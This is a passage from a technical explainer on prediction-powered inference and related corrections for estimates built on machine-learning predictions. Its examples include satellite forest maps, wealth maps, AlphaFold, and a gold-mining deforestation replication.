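The Amazon result deserves the least weight. A single correctly labeled clearing is enough to refute the claim that no forest was lost, so the counts of 21 and 35 labels reflect the statistical test more than the number of field visits a useful estimate would take. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) points out that the 21 also excludes the labels the team had already used to adapt the forest model. Excluding training labels is fair for AlphaFold, which anyone can use ready-made, but it overstates PPI's advantage when a research team has to build or adapt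 its own model.

### When the same labels train the model

A team with 500 labels and no model could train on 250 and keep the other 250 for the rectifier. This is valid, but the correction then uses only half the labels. Using all 500 for both purposes is worse because it makes the correction too small, as in the house-price test by Song and colleagues.

Zrnic and Candès propose cross-prediction, which uses every label for both training and correction. The team divides the 500 labels at random into, say, ten groups of 50. It trains a model on nine groups, uses it to predict the remaining group, and records the errors. Repeating this for each group gives ten models and one prediction error for each of the 500 labeled units. Every model also predicts all the unlabeled units. The estimate is the average of those predictions minus the average of the 500 errors. It is unbiased because each error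 comes from a model that was not trained on that unit's label.

On the Amazon data, with 319 to 957 labels, cross-prediction gave narrower intervals than labels alone or PPI with a single split. Its results also varied less between random splits because they did not depend on which labels were in the training half.

The method requires the training procedure to be stable, meaning that models trained on slightly different sets of labels make increasingly similar predictions as the sample grows. Zrnic and Candès concede that this is hard to verify for a complex model, though coverage held up across their experiments. Leakage is a more ordinary danger. If the team chooses the model's settings using all 500 labels before dividing them into groups, some information about each group leaks into the model that was supposed to be trained without it.

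### PPI++ and the weight λ

Basic PPI applies the full correction whether the model is good or bad, which is why the coin-flipping model made the interval wider. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight, λ, that controls how much the outputs count. For a mean, the estimate becomes

(average label) + λ × (average output over the N units − average output over the n labeled units)

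Setting λ to 1 gives basic PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the model. The value that minimizes the variance is

λ = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) σ²(f)]

where Cov(Y, f) is the covariance between labels and outputs. The factor 1 + n/N lowers the weight when there are few outputs, because their average is then uncertain too.

In the complaints example, λ is about 0.86. The estimate moves from 28% to 27.9% and the margin barely changes, since the model was already good. For the coin-flipping model, λ is close to zero, and the margin falls back from 5.9 points to about 3.9. The gain is greatest for a mediocre model. In one simulation in *PPI++*, the model's outputs were the true values plus random noise of equal variance. Basic PPI was no more precise there than using the labels alone, but setting λ to about one half reduced the variance by nearly 50%.

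PPI++ also made the method practical for more complicated regressions. The original procedure for logistic regression tested every combination of coefficient values on a grid, which becomes unworkable beyond two or three coefficients. PPI++ computes an estimate directly and builds a confidence interval around it.

### The same estimators in survey sampling

Survey statisticians had both estimators decades earlier. Mozer (2026) shows in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that, for a mean, basic PPI is identical to the difference estimator that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976. PPI++ is the generalized regression estimator, with λ in place of a regression slope. Survey statisticians call the prediction errors residuals and the model's outputs auxiliary information.

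In the clearing example, the map marks 5% of the region as cleared, so its average output is 0.050. It wrongly includes 1,000 hectares and omits 3,800, so the rectifier, its average prediction error, is (1,000 − 3,800) / 100,000 = −0.028. Subtracting the rectifier from the average output gives 0.050 − (−0.028) = 0.078, or 7,800 hectares, which matches the stratified estimate.

As with the error matrix, the rectifier is correct only if each sample point is weighted in proportion to the area it represents. The standard PPI formula assumes that every unit had the same chance of being labeled, though survey textbooks treat unequal chances as routine. With 20 false clearings and 16 omitted ones in the sample, an unweighted average over the 500 points would give a rectifier of (20 − 16) / 500 = +0.008. Basic PPI would then lower the estimate to 4,200 hectares, which is further from 7,800 than the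 uncorrected map's estimate.

With 500 points spread at random over the whole region, the best weight λ is the share of land truly cleared where the map shows clearing minus the share truly cleared where it does not, or 0.80 − 0.04 = 0.76. With this weight, PPI is exactly the post-stratified estimator. Its margin is about 1,860 hectares, compared with 1,900 for basic PPI and 2,350 for labels alone.

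Mozer argues that the PPI literature has not fully acknowledged this ancestry. That is a little harsh on the original paper, in which Angelopoulos and colleagues called their estimator of the mean "the difference estimator". The criticism is fairer to *PPI++*, which set survey methods aside as limited to simple target quantities and not using machine learning. The claim about machine learning was out of date, since survey statisticians were already using models such as random forests for this purpose.

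Design-based inference treats the population as fixed and only the choice of units to label as random, whereas PPI treats all the units as draws from some larger process. If the agency wants the share of billing errors among the complaints it received this year, and the model has coded every one of them, the average output is a known number and the term σ²(f)/N disappears. If it wants the underlying rate at which customers complain about billing, the term stays. The difference is usually negligible when outputs far outnumber labels, but it is still worth stating which quantity is the target.

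For means and totals, an agency can rely on formulas with a fifty-year record. PPI adds a single method that also covers medians, logistic regressions and similar quantities, along with cross-prediction and easy-to-use software. Survey sampling offers more guidance on collecting labels, such as Neyman allocation, which here means labeling more units where the prediction errors vary most. Survey statisticians also routinely estimate separately within subgroups, which in PPI means using a separate rectifier for each treatment group in an experiment.

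### Can tuned PPI do harm?

*PPI++*, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, says that its intervals "always improve on classical intervals", which use labels alone. The proof applies as the number of labels grows without limit, but people use PPI because they have few labels, and they must estimate λ from those same labels.

Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out the exact variance for small samples, assuming an effectively unlimited supply of outputs. If labels and outputs follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with correlation ρ, the variance of tuned PPI divided by the variance from labels alone is

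1 + [1 − (n − 2)ρ²] / (n − 1)

This is below 1 only if the absolute value of the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). With 27 labels, the threshold is 1/√25, or 0.2. Below the threshold, the error in estimating λ removes more precision than the outputs add.

The loss in precision is small, however. With 27 labels, the variance rises by 1/26, or about 4%, if the outputs are useless, and falls by 20% if the correlation is 0.5. A researcher who has some reason to trust the model can therefore reasonably expect to gain precision by using its outputs.

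The more serious problem is that the reported interval doesn't reflect any loss of precision. The usual formula treats λ as a known constant, although the analyst chose it to minimize the variance in this sample. Mani and colleagues prove that the resulting variance estimate is always lower than the one from labels alone, even when the true variance is higher. An analyst who runs both methods will therefore always see a narrower interval from PPI++, even if the model's predictions are uninformative. On the AlphaFold data, with a strong correlation of 0.81 but only 20 labels, PPI++ had 87% coverage, lower than with labels alone.

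Their remedy is cross-fitting, which applies the logic of cross-prediction to the weight. The analyst splits the labels in half, estimates λ on one half and uses it to compute the estimate on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. This removes the bias that reusing the labels can cause when the data are not Gaussian. In the AlphaFold tests, it restored coverage to the level obtained with labels alone. But each λ is estimated from half as many labels, so the threshold rises to 1/√(n/2 − 2), and a correlation of 0.2 is enough only with more than 54 labels, up from 27.

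| Number of labels | Correlation needed if all labels set λ | Correlation needed with cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 54 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

These thresholds are only a rough guide for other kinds of data. On the AlphaFold data, where the labels are yes or no, cross-fitted PPI++ began to beat labels alone at about 20 labels, while the Gaussian formula predicts about 8. In those tests, reusing all the labels to set λ tended to give a more accurate estimate than cross-fitting, but with a misleading interval. Cross-fitting loses a little accuracy but gives a trustworthy margin of error, so it seems the better choice for any figure that others will rely on.

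With hundreds of labels, it is close to true that tuning never hurts, but it may not help either. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, Xu and Sun (2026) construct a case in which the model's output rises with the true value in half the population and falls with it in the other half. The overall correlation is zero, so the best λ is zero and PPI++ discards the outputs, even though they contain information. Using the outputs from only one half recovers some of that information. The example is artificial, but a single weight for the whole population may also be a poor fit for a model that works well in some parts of the population and badly in others.

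### Deciding before labeling

Since the benefit depends on ρ, a researcher should use a power analysis to estimate the benefit before paying for the main set of labels. Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size, and the analysis finds how many labels are needed to reach a chosen level, often 80%. When outputs are plentiful, PPI++ needs about 1 − ρ² times as many labels as a study without a model.

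Accuracy is a poor substitute for ρ² here. The language model's complaint labels and the clearing map are both 95.2% accurate, but ρ² is 0.78 for the complaints and 0.38 for the clearings. The language model therefore replaces about 78% of the labels, and the map only 38%. Clearings are rarer, so the same number of mistakes is larger relative to the number of clearings and lowers ρ² more.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* applies the method to three medical datasets, each time aiming for 80% power.

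| Study | What the model uses | ρ² | Labels needed without the model | Labels needed with PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of two types of pancreas cell | Identity of the donor | 0.14 | 785 | 740 |
| Shares of two types of pancreas cell | Activity of 20 genes | 0.98 | 785 | 306 |
| Average blood pressure | Age, sex, race and body measurements | 0.26 | 187 | 142 |
| Prevalence of melanoma | Skin images | under 0.05 | 1,334 | 1,296 |

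The melanoma model ranked images fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A cruder model that ignored the images scored 0.72, but switching to the better model reduced the planned number of labels by only three, from 1,299 to 1,296. Melanoma appeared in only 1.8% of the images, and at that rate even a useful ranking leaves most of the variation in the labels unexplained.

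The 20-gene model has the opposite problem, which is that it coded too few cells. With ρ² at 0.98, about 16 labels should be enough by the rule of thumb. The plan needed 306 because the model had coded only 500 other cells, and the average over those 500 was itself uncertain. With 2,000 cells, the same formula gives fewer than 30 labels. Simulations in the study suggest that the benefit of more outputs levels off once there are 10 to 20 for every label.

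A researcher can estimate ρ from a small pilot sample or take it from published tests of the model on similar data. For a yes-or-no classifier, the researcher can calculate it from the prevalence of the class and the model's error rates in each direction. Mani and colleagues recommend trying a range of plausible values, because a researcher who assumes nothing about the model has no basis for choosing a method. In their worked example with a yes-or-no outcome, no method was best across the whole plausible range with 20 labels, while PPI++ was best throughout with 50. The power formulas are also least reliable below about 25 labels, where they can overstate a study's power. With so few labels, a researcher without good prior evidence of a strong correlation should probably leave the model out.

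## Estimating the effects of policies from predicted data

Researchers usually judge whether a policy worked by comparing places or people it reached with others it did not. Map errors cancel in this comparison only if they are the same in both groups, and they often differ.

Suppose a government pays landowners in some areas to keep their forest standing. Over the next few years, 10% of the land in the control areas, where nobody is paid, loses its forest, compared with 6% in the treated areas. If the areas were otherwise alike, the true effect of the payments is −4 percentage points. A satellite map detects 80% of the loss in the control areas but only 50% in the treated areas, perhaps because landowners there now clear small patches that are hard to see. The map has no false detections, so it shows losses of 8% and 3%, and the effect appears to be −5 points. If the two groups cover equal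 areas, the map is still 97.5% accurate.

The same map could make a useless policy look successful. If the payments had saved no forest and only led people to clear it in smaller patches, the true loss would be 10% in both groups. The map would show a loss of 8% without payments and 5% with them, an apparent effect of −3 points.

### The bias in a regression coefficient

Let X be the treatment (1 for treated areas and 0 for control areas), Y the true outcome, Ŷ the model's output and ν the prediction error, Ŷ − Y. A regression of the true outcome on the treatment has the slope Cov(Y, X) / Var(X). A researcher who uses the model's output instead replaces Y with Y + ν. Since the covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances, the slope becomes

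Cov(Ŷ, X) / Var(X) = Cov(Y, X) / Var(X) + Cov(ν, X) / Var(X)

The first term on the right is the slope we would estimate from true outcomes, and the second is the bias. When X is 0 or 1, the bias equals the average error in the treated group minus the average error in the control group. In the forest example, these average errors are −3 and −2 points, so the bias is −1 point. When X is continuous, such as distance from a road, the bias is the slope from regressing the error on X.

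The formula includes neither the map's accuracy nor its average error, so even a map with small errors gives a biased slope if those errors rise or fall with X. Error is called differential when its average differs between the groups being compared.

### Three sources of differential error

Gordon, Ayers and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Control*, distinguish three ways in which prediction error can become correlated with a treatment.

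Error can depend on the true outcome. For example, satellite estimates of air pollution understate high concentrations, so they understate the benefit of a policy that brings high concentrations down. Yes-or-no outcomes always have this problem. A model can only err downward on a plot that lost its forest and only upward on a plot that kept it, so the error is negatively correlated with the truth. In the forest example, even a map that detected 80% of the loss everywhere would give a biased estimate. It would show losses of 8% and 4.8%, an effect of −3.2 points instead of −4, because it would miss more loss where the true loss is larger.

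Error can also depend on a third factor that is related to the treatment. Suppose owners of moist land are more likely to join the payment program, and moist land looks greener from above, so the map overstates its forest. Soil moisture then biases the estimated effect even if it doesn't affect how much forest people clear. Researchers usually look for confounders that affect both the treatment and the true outcome, so they would have no reason to adjust for soil moisture.

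Finally, the treatment can change the measurement error. Gordon and colleagues give the example of a cash transfer that recipients spend on irrigation and high-yielding crops. If the map misclassifies those crops as forest more often than it did whatever grew there before, the transfer will seem to have protected trees.

A randomized trial addresses only one of the three kinds of error. A lottery makes enrollment independent of soil moisture, so on average such third factors don't bias the estimate. The other two kinds arise after the lottery, when the treatment changes the outcome or the landscape and the prediction error changes with it. Instrumental variables, which use an outside source of variation in who gets treated, have the same limitation.

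Gordon and colleagues argue that even a well-trained model can make errors that are correlated with the treatment, because its training data are limited. A model learns little about kinds of land that are rare in its training data or that have poor imagery, and treated areas may contain more of that land. Such errors mean that the model has missed information that could have improved its predictions, but giving it the treatment status as an extra input doesn't reliably help, and in some cases it can make the bias worse.

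### Shrinkage in wealth maps

In maps of household wealth, for example, the error depends on the true outcome. Many countries rarely survey wealth, so researchers train models to predict it from satellite images. Suppose a village scores 80 on a 0-to-100 wealth index, but thousands of villages that look similar from above score about 70. A prediction close to 70 minimizes the expected squared error. Predicting this way everywhere makes rich places look poorer than they are and poor places look richer, which is called shrinkage toward the mean.

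*Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, 2025) measured the shrinkage using about 69,000 survey clusters, each of 20 to 30 households, in 30 African countries. The models' predictions accounted for about 75% of the variation in wealth (R² ≈ 0.75). But when true wealth differed by one point, predicted wealth differed by only 0.79 points on average.

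They describe shrinkage with a linear equation, Ŷ = kY + m + e, where k is the shrinkage factor, m is a constant and e is noise unrelated to the treatment. The prediction error is then (k − 1)Y + m + e. By the covariance formula, the bias is (k − 1) times the true effect, so the estimated effect is k times the true one. With k = 0.79, a program that raised wealth by 10 points would appear to raise it by 7.9.

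Shrinkage is a by-product of good prediction. If villages predicted to score 60 average 60, and the same holds for every other predicted score, then k, the fraction of a true difference that remains in the predictions on average, equals R². We should therefore expect a well-trained model with an R² of 0.75 to shrink differences by about a quarter.

But the shrinkage factor describes differences between villages, while a program changes wealth within them. *Prediction decomposition for causal analysis* (Reich, 2026) shows that predictions can capture such differences and still miss the changes. A model that predicts people's spending from their phone records might mostly learn which neighborhoods are wealthy. A cash transfer doesn't move anyone to another neighborhood, so the predictions would barely change even if recipients spent much more. Reich points to cash-transfer research in which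 the surveyed outcomes showed an effect and the predicted outcomes did not.

Reich separately measures how fully a model's predictions capture lasting differences between people, ordinary changes in one person over time, and changes caused by the treatment. Each kind of variation has a coefficient, which is 1 if the predictions capture it fully and 0 if they miss it. The estimated effect equals the true effect times the treatment coefficient, whatever the other two coefficients are. Overall accuracy, however, mostly depends on how well the model captures lasting differences, because they are usually the largest. In his simulations, which he based on a real study, the standard deviation was 1,400 for lasting differences and 600 for changes over time. A model that captured the lasting differences perfectly and nothing else would have an R² of 0.84, but the estimated effect of every treatment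 would be zero.

Measuring the treatment coefficient directly requires true outcomes from an experiment, and a researcher who has enough of them has little need for the model. Reich proposes a substitute that only requires measuring untreated people twice. The researcher regresses the change in each person's prediction on the change in their true outcome, and the slope estimates how well the predictions track ordinary changes over time. A slope near zero is a strong reason to doubt the model, but a slope near one is a weaker reason to trust it, because Reich only conjectures that a model that tracks ordinary changes will also track those caused by a treatment. For example, predictions from phone records might track changes over the harvest season well but miss changes in what families buy with a transfer.

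### One rectifier or two

PPI can remove differential error only if the analyst estimates the correction separately for each group. In the forest example, suppose an agency has reference labels for a random sample of plots, half of them treated. The prediction error averages −2.5 points across all these plots. Subtracting this single rectifier raises both map figures by 2.5 points.

| | Loss in control areas | Loss in treated areas | Effect (points) |
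|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 10% | 6% | −4 |
| Map alone | 8% | 3% | −5 |
| Map with one pooled rectifier | 10.5% | 5.5% | −5 |
| Map with a rectifier for each group | 10% | 6% | −4 |

The pooled rectifier corrects the average loss over both groups, which is 8%, but it leaves the effect at −5 because it adds the same amount, 2.5 points, to each side of the comparison. More labels don't help, because they only measure that amount more precisely, and it still cancels. Mozer proves that this holds whatever the size of the reference sample or the mix of groups in it.

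Separate rectifiers of −2 and −3 points restore the true effect. This is the two-group version of PPI's correction for a regression slope.

Some analysts instead use the true value wherever they have a label and the model's output everywhere else. This reduces the bias only by the share of units that have labels. If a tenth of the plots in each group had labels, the estimated effect would be −4.9.

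With 500 labels in each group and a map that covers a very large number of plots, the corrected estimate would be −4 points, plus or minus 1.9, compared with a margin of 3.4 from the labels alone. But the same labels could not reliably show that the map was biased, because the one-point difference in error is smaller than the margin around it. Detecting it in 80% of studies would take about 3,800 labels per group. In a simulation about roads and forest cover, Gordon and colleagues similarly found that researchers would need more than 2,500 labels to detect the bias that often. So an analyst shouldn't make the correction depend on a significant test for differential error, because a small reference sample will often miss a bias that is large enough to matter.

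### When the explanatory variables are predicted

The covariance formula covers errors in the outcome. Researchers also use predictions as explanatory variables, for example when they relate flood insurance claims to mapped wetland loss, or crop yields to satellite estimates of air pollution. Errors in an explanatory variable can be more harmful, because even pure noise, which would average out in an outcome, weakens the variable's estimated relationship with the outcome. This happens because some of the variation in the predicted variable is error.

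In *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps*, Lu, Kluger and colleagues (2025) showed how errors in data can bias regression coefficients. They used 67,968 squares of land in the United States, each about a kilometer across, for which they knew the true forest cover, population and elevation. They regressed forest cover on the other two variables, then repeated the regression after adding controlled errors to the data. Noise in forest cover caused no bias. Enough noise in population to lower its R² to 0.68 roughly halved its coefficient. It also biased the coefficient of elevation, which had no error, because elevation is correlated with population.

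They also simulated saturation, in which predictions level off at high values, as often happens with satellite data. Using a saturated population map with an R² of 0.92 nearly doubled the estimated coefficient. Even with an R² of 0.997, which few users would think to question, the 95% interval excluded the true coefficient.

Basic PPI doesn't extend easily to this situation. It corrects the equation that the regression solves, and when explanatory variables contain errors, the corrected equation may no longer have a single well-behaved solution. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, instead correct the finished coefficients, with a method they call Predict-Then-Debias. The analyst runs the same regression three times:

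1. on model outputs for the large set of units without labels;
2. on reference labels for the reference sample;
3. on model outputs for the reference sample.

To correct a coefficient estimated from predicted data, the analyst subtracts the error that the predictions cause in a reference sample, which has both predictions and measurements. Suppose a regression of house prices on predicted night-time light gives a coefficient of 0.50 across the country. In the reference sample, the coefficient is 0.45 with predicted light and 0.33 with measured light. The predictions inflate it by 0.12 there, so the corrected national estimate is 0.38. As in PPI++, the analyst can weight the model outputs to minimize the variance, with a separate weight for each coefficient.

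Kluger and colleagues use the bootstrap to compute the confidence interval. A computer draws a new dataset at random from the original, with replacement, and repeats the whole calculation. After about 2,000 repeats, the middle 95% of the estimates form the interval. This works for almost any regression that standard software can run and requires no new formula. The method assumes that every unit had a known chance of being labeled, strictly between zero and one, and that the samples are large. It makes no assumption about the size or pattern of the prediction errors. There are versions for weighted, clustered and stratified labels, but Kluger and colleagues prove only the weighted version valid and rely on earlier work for the other two.

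Lu and colleagues applied the method to four regressions. They express the benefit as a gain in effective sample size, which here compares the number of labels they would have needed to get an equally narrow interval without the map to the number they used.

| Regression | Variables taken from a map | Labels | Map units | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon on roads, rivers, elevation and slope | Deforestation | 1,386 | 963,548 | 1.2 times for distance to river, 1.4 for elevation |
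| US tree cover on aridity, elevation and slope | Tree cover | 983 | 983,238 | 6.5 times for aridity |
| US house prices on income, night-time light and road length | Light and road length | 500 | 46,418 | 16.7 times for income, 1.6 for road length |
| US forest cover on elevation and population | Forest cover and population | 500 | 67,968 | 6.6 times for elevation |

The headline 17-fold gain is for the coefficient on income, which was measured at every location and needed no prediction. That coefficient was almost unbiased even before the correction. For road length, which came from the map, the 500 labels were equivalent to only about 800. Gains within a single regression can differ by a factor of ten, so a researcher planning a study should look at the gain for the coefficient of interest.

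In the two regressions with known true coefficients, the errors in the uncorrected estimates ranged from −18.9% to +64.3%, and only the interval for income contained the true coefficient. In the Amazon regression, deforestation appeared to decline significantly with distance from a river when estimated from the map alone, but the corrected interval included zero, as did the interval based on labels alone.

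Kluger and colleagues then tested how often their intervals contained the true value in seven experiments on four datasets, which included AlphaFold's predictions of disordered protein regions and a census file with predicted disability status. They hid most of the true values and repeated each experiment 500 times. The 90% intervals did so about 90% of the time or slightly more often. The uncorrected coefficients were sometimes off by a third or more, often in the direction that made effects look larger. An effect found in noisy data therefore isn't necessarily real, despite the common argument that errors only make real effects look smaller. In a talk on the method, *An approach for reliably leveraging machine learning predictions in subsequent statistical analyses*, Kluger (2026) reported intervals up to four times narrower than those from labels alone, equivalent to having 16 times as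 many labels.

Neighboring plots tend to resemble each other, but Lu and colleagues do not account for this in their intervals. They suspect that doing so would widen the intervals only slightly, because a small random sample is usually spread thinly over a large region. This is plausible for the regressions they ran, but less so when the labels come in clusters.

### Gold mining and forest loss in Africa

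Gordon and colleagues applied the correction to a 2025 study by Girard, Molina-Millán and Vic, which reported that small-scale gold mining causes substantial deforestation in Africa. Girard and colleagues divided the continent into cells half a degree across and tested whether forest loss rose more in cells with gold-bearing geology after the world gold price went up. They measured forest loss with the Hansen map.

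This design compares each cell with itself over time, so it already removes map error that stays constant within a cell, but not error that grows as deforestation grows.

To measure the errors, Gordon and colleagues needed reference labels that showed when each place lost its forest. The best public dataset contained only 149 deforested pixels in Africa and didn't record how likely each pixel was to be selected. So they drew 50,000 random pixels from the continent and chose 2,000 to label, 400 where the Hansen map showed loss and 1,600 where it did not. Within each group they favored pixels where a preliminary model's predictions were uncertain, and used weights to keep the sample representative. Two people examined the historical imagery of each pixel and recorded the first year of any deforestation, and a third settled disagreements.

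The map was generally accurate, but false detections were concentrated in the dense forests of central Africa, and missed clearings were more common in drier regions with sparse trees.

| Estimate of the gold-price effect | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen map, uncorrected | 0.0018 | 0.0010 to 0.0026 |
| Hansen map, corrected with the labels | 0.0008 | −0.0070 to 0.0083 |
| Purpose-built model, corrected with the labels | 0.0007 | −0.0049 to 0.0080 |

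The coefficients measure the change in the probability that a pixel is deforested. After the correction, the estimated effect is less than half as large and indistinguishable from zero. But the original estimate also lies well inside both corrected intervals, as do effects four times as large. The replication therefore shows that the published interval was far too narrow, because it was calculated as if the map had no errors, but not that gold mining has no effect on deforestation.

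The estimated bias in the uncorrected coefficient was 0.0013, with a standard error of 0.0050. A researcher who tested for bias first would have found no statistically significant bias and might have kept the original result, even though the best estimate of the bias was more than two-thirds the size of the effect.

More labels would settle the question, but shrinking the margin of error to the size of the original effect would require about 18 times as many, or more than 35,000. This is because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. The labels also contain errors. Annotators had to judge whether vegetation was over five meters tall and whether a pixel had lost more than half its tree cover, sometimes using coarse images from the early 2000s.

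### Alternatives and what they assume

PPI and Predict-Then-Debias assume almost nothing about prediction errors, but they need a representative reference sample from the population under study. The main alternatives make stronger assumptions to get more information from the labels or to avoid the need for new ones.

In multiple imputation, the analyst uses the labeled units to model how the true values depend on the predictions and other known variables, draws several plausible sets of the missing true values from that model, runs the regression on each set, and combines the results. The method can handle errors in outcomes, explanatory variables or both, and the errors can differ between groups. But the confidence intervals are reliable only if the analyst's model of the true values is right. Lu and colleagues cite tests in which 95% intervals from multiple imputation had less than 80%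 coverage. When Gordon and colleagues used the method to relate forest cover to roads in West Africa, it reduced the bias but did less well than PPI or Predict-Then-Debias.

Adversarial training, which Gordon and colleagues adapted from research on algorithmic fairness, is meant to prevent differential error in the predictions. While one model learns to predict forest cover, a second model, the adversary, uses the first model's errors to predict whether each plot was treated. Training penalizes the first model whenever the adversary succeeds. In the simplest version, the penalty is proportional to the absolute value of the covariance between the error and the treatment, which is the numerator of the bias formula. The researcher doesn't need to know what causes the errors to use this method.

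In the West African data, an ordinary model predicted too much forest near roads and too little far from them, although its average error was close to zero. Adversarial training evened out the error across distances and gave the most precise estimates of any method tested, with Predict-Then-Debias close behind. In a harder simulation, where the images contained no information about the source of the bias, PPI and Predict-Then-Debias did better than adversarial training.

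The method requires a separate model for each research question, because a map whose errors are unrelated to roads may still have errors related to gold mines. The researcher must also choose the size of the penalty. If it is too small, the bias remains, and if it is too large, the predictions can become little better than random. There is also no general guarantee that the method removes the bias. In the gold-mining study, the purpose-built model on its own gave an estimated effect one-eighteenth the size of the uncorrected map's, with a very narrow interval that excluded zero. Gordon and colleagues consider that interval overly precise and recommend following adversarial training with a correction based on labels. Using their model this way made the final interval about a sixth narrower, based on the published limits.

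For cases where nobody can collect new labels, Pettersson and colleagues want one team to publish a wealth map that many others can use to study different programs. Household surveys in Africa cost millions of dollars, and cuts to US foreign aid have made new ones less likely. The paper's simplest method, linear calibration, uses surveys that the map's makers set aside during training to estimate the slope k and intercept m of the line relating predicted to surveyed wealth. Users then replace each prediction Ŷ with (Ŷ − m) / k. With k = 0.79, an apparent effect of 7.9 points becomes 10.

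This works if the treatment affects the prediction only through true wealth, and at the same rate k that holds between villages. Reich's argument gives a reason to doubt that. If a model has learned only the lasting differences between places, the apparent effect of a program is zero, and it remains zero after dividing by 0.79. In the forest example, calibration would make the estimate worse. Calibrating on untreated land, where the map detects 80% of the loss, would give a k of 0.8. Dividing the apparent effect of −5 by 0.8 gives −6.25, which is further from the true effect of −4.

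They also propose a more flexible correction based on Tweedie's formula, which adjusts each value according to how common nearby values are. In their simulations, each additional point of true effect raised the estimated effect by 0.54 points without correction, 1.01 with linear calibration and 0.995 with the Tweedie correction. They assumed in these simulations that the noise was unrelated to the treatment, so the results do not test that assumption.

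The formula in the 2025 version is hard to reconcile with those results. It applies the adjustment separately within the treated and control groups, where it averages zero, so it can change an estimated effect only through division by k. Pettersson and colleagues set k to 1 in their tests, so the printed formula would not have changed the estimates. They presumably tested a different formula. Linear calibration is easier to verify.

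The test on real data compared African districts that had received aid projects from the World Bank or China with districts that had not. Differences estimated from predicted wealth were off by an average of 0.69 index points, compared with 0.57 after the Tweedie correction. PPI with new labels for 10% of the villages was off by 0.73, but it became more accurate than the Tweedie correction as the number of labels grew. Because the test compared average wealth after the projects, the differences include any that existed before the aid arrived. The test is therefore good evidence that the correction recovers differences between places, but much weaker evidence that it recovers a program's effects.

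Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2026) suggest using the same corrections for pollution indices and for indicators produced by language models. In the 2025 version of the study, they warn users not to treat the corrected predictions as fully unbiased, because the methods address only shrinkage. Even a few hundred reference labels from both treated and control areas would provide some check on whether shrinkage is the only problem.

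## The reference sample and its failures

The corrections described so far all depend on the reference sample. If its labels come from unusual places, contain mistakes or were used to train the model, the corrected figure can be wrong, and its confidence interval usually won't reflect the error.

### Labels from places that are easy to reach

Governments use crop maps to estimate production, check farmers' subsidy claims and watch for food shortages. The reference labels usually come from field teams, who drive along roads and skip fields that are small, steep or remote. Developers then train a classifier on some of these labels and test it on the rest, so the reported score describes only the kinds of places the teams visited.

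*Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias* (Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft technical report, measures how far this inflates the score. It covers five European regions (Goriška in Slovenia, Osnabrück in Germany, and Hérault, Vaucluse and Bouches-du-Rhône in France) where farmers declare the crop on each parcel to claim subsidies. These records gave a reference label for every declared parcel, so the researchers could calculate the classifier's true performance. The classifier had to separate each region's most common crop, either vines or silage maize, from all the others.

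The score they used is macro-F1. For a single class,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the share of parcels that the classifier correctly assigns to the class, FP the share it wrongly assigns to it, and FN the share it misses. F1 is low if either user's or producer's accuracy is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the classes' F1 scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The clearing map from the earlier example has an F1 of 0.625 for clearings and 0.974 for uncleared land, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.80 despite its overall accuracy of 95.2%.

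The researchers simulated six collection practices found in survey manuals and earlier studies. In each run, they simulated collecting 1,000 labels under one practice. They then scored the classifier by five-fold cross-validation, which trains a model on four fifths of the labels, tests it on the remaining fifth, and repeats until each fifth has been used for testing. The table shows how far this score exceeded the true macro-F1.

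| Collection practice | Smallest gap in any region | Largest gap in any region |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection, for comparison | −0.008 | +0.009 |
| Favor fields near roads | −0.020 | +0.007 |
| Favor fields near settlements | −0.009 | +0.012 |
| Favor gentle slopes | +0.022 | +0.112 |
| Favor low elevations | +0.008 | +0.115 |
| Stay within one pilot region | +0.011 | +0.171 |
| Favor large parcels | +0.031 | +0.198 |

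Roadside sampling had little effect on the score. A collection practice distorts the score only if the classifier performs differently in the places left out, and the fields near roads in these regions were apparently much like the rest. Favoring large parcels caused the largest error, overstating macro-F1 by 0.198 in Goriška. In Osnabrück, no practice raised the score by more than about 0.03.

These gaps are near the upper end of what such practices produce, because the researchers picked regions where they expected trouble and, for each practice, kept the strength that gave the largest average gap. But they applied only one practice at a time, while a real team may avoid both small fields and steep ones.

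### Cross-validation as a check on maps

Map makers have long distrusted cross-validation with random splits. Neighboring places resemble each other, so when labels come in clusters, a random split puts near-copies of the training data into the test set. A common alternative is block cross-validation, which divides the region into squares and holds out whole squares.

The evaluation method can change how accurate a map appears. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a study of forest biomass in central Africa in which the share of variation explained (R²) ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on the method. A global map of soil nematodes had an R² of 0.46 with random splits and 0.19 with spatial ones. In 2021 Wadoux and colleagues objected that spatial splits can underestimate accuracy, because they test a model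 farther from its training data than the map requires. They recommended drawing a probability sample instead.

Linnenbrink and colleagues reran the Wadoux simulation, which predicts forest biomass in part of the Amazon basin, and found that each side was right about some cases. When the labels were scattered at random, random splits gave nearly the right error and block splits overestimated it. Random splits underestimated the error when the labels were clustered. They therefore favor splits that match the map's actual task. One such method, kNNDM, forms the groups so that the distance from a test label to the nearest training label resembles the distance from a typical map location to the nearest label. kNNDM worked well except when the model had to predict an entirely new region, where every form of cross-validation was too optimistic.

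In the crop-map study, neither blocks nor distance matching solved the problem. The next table shows each method's average error for the most damaging practice in each region. The last two columns use weights, which the next subsection explains.
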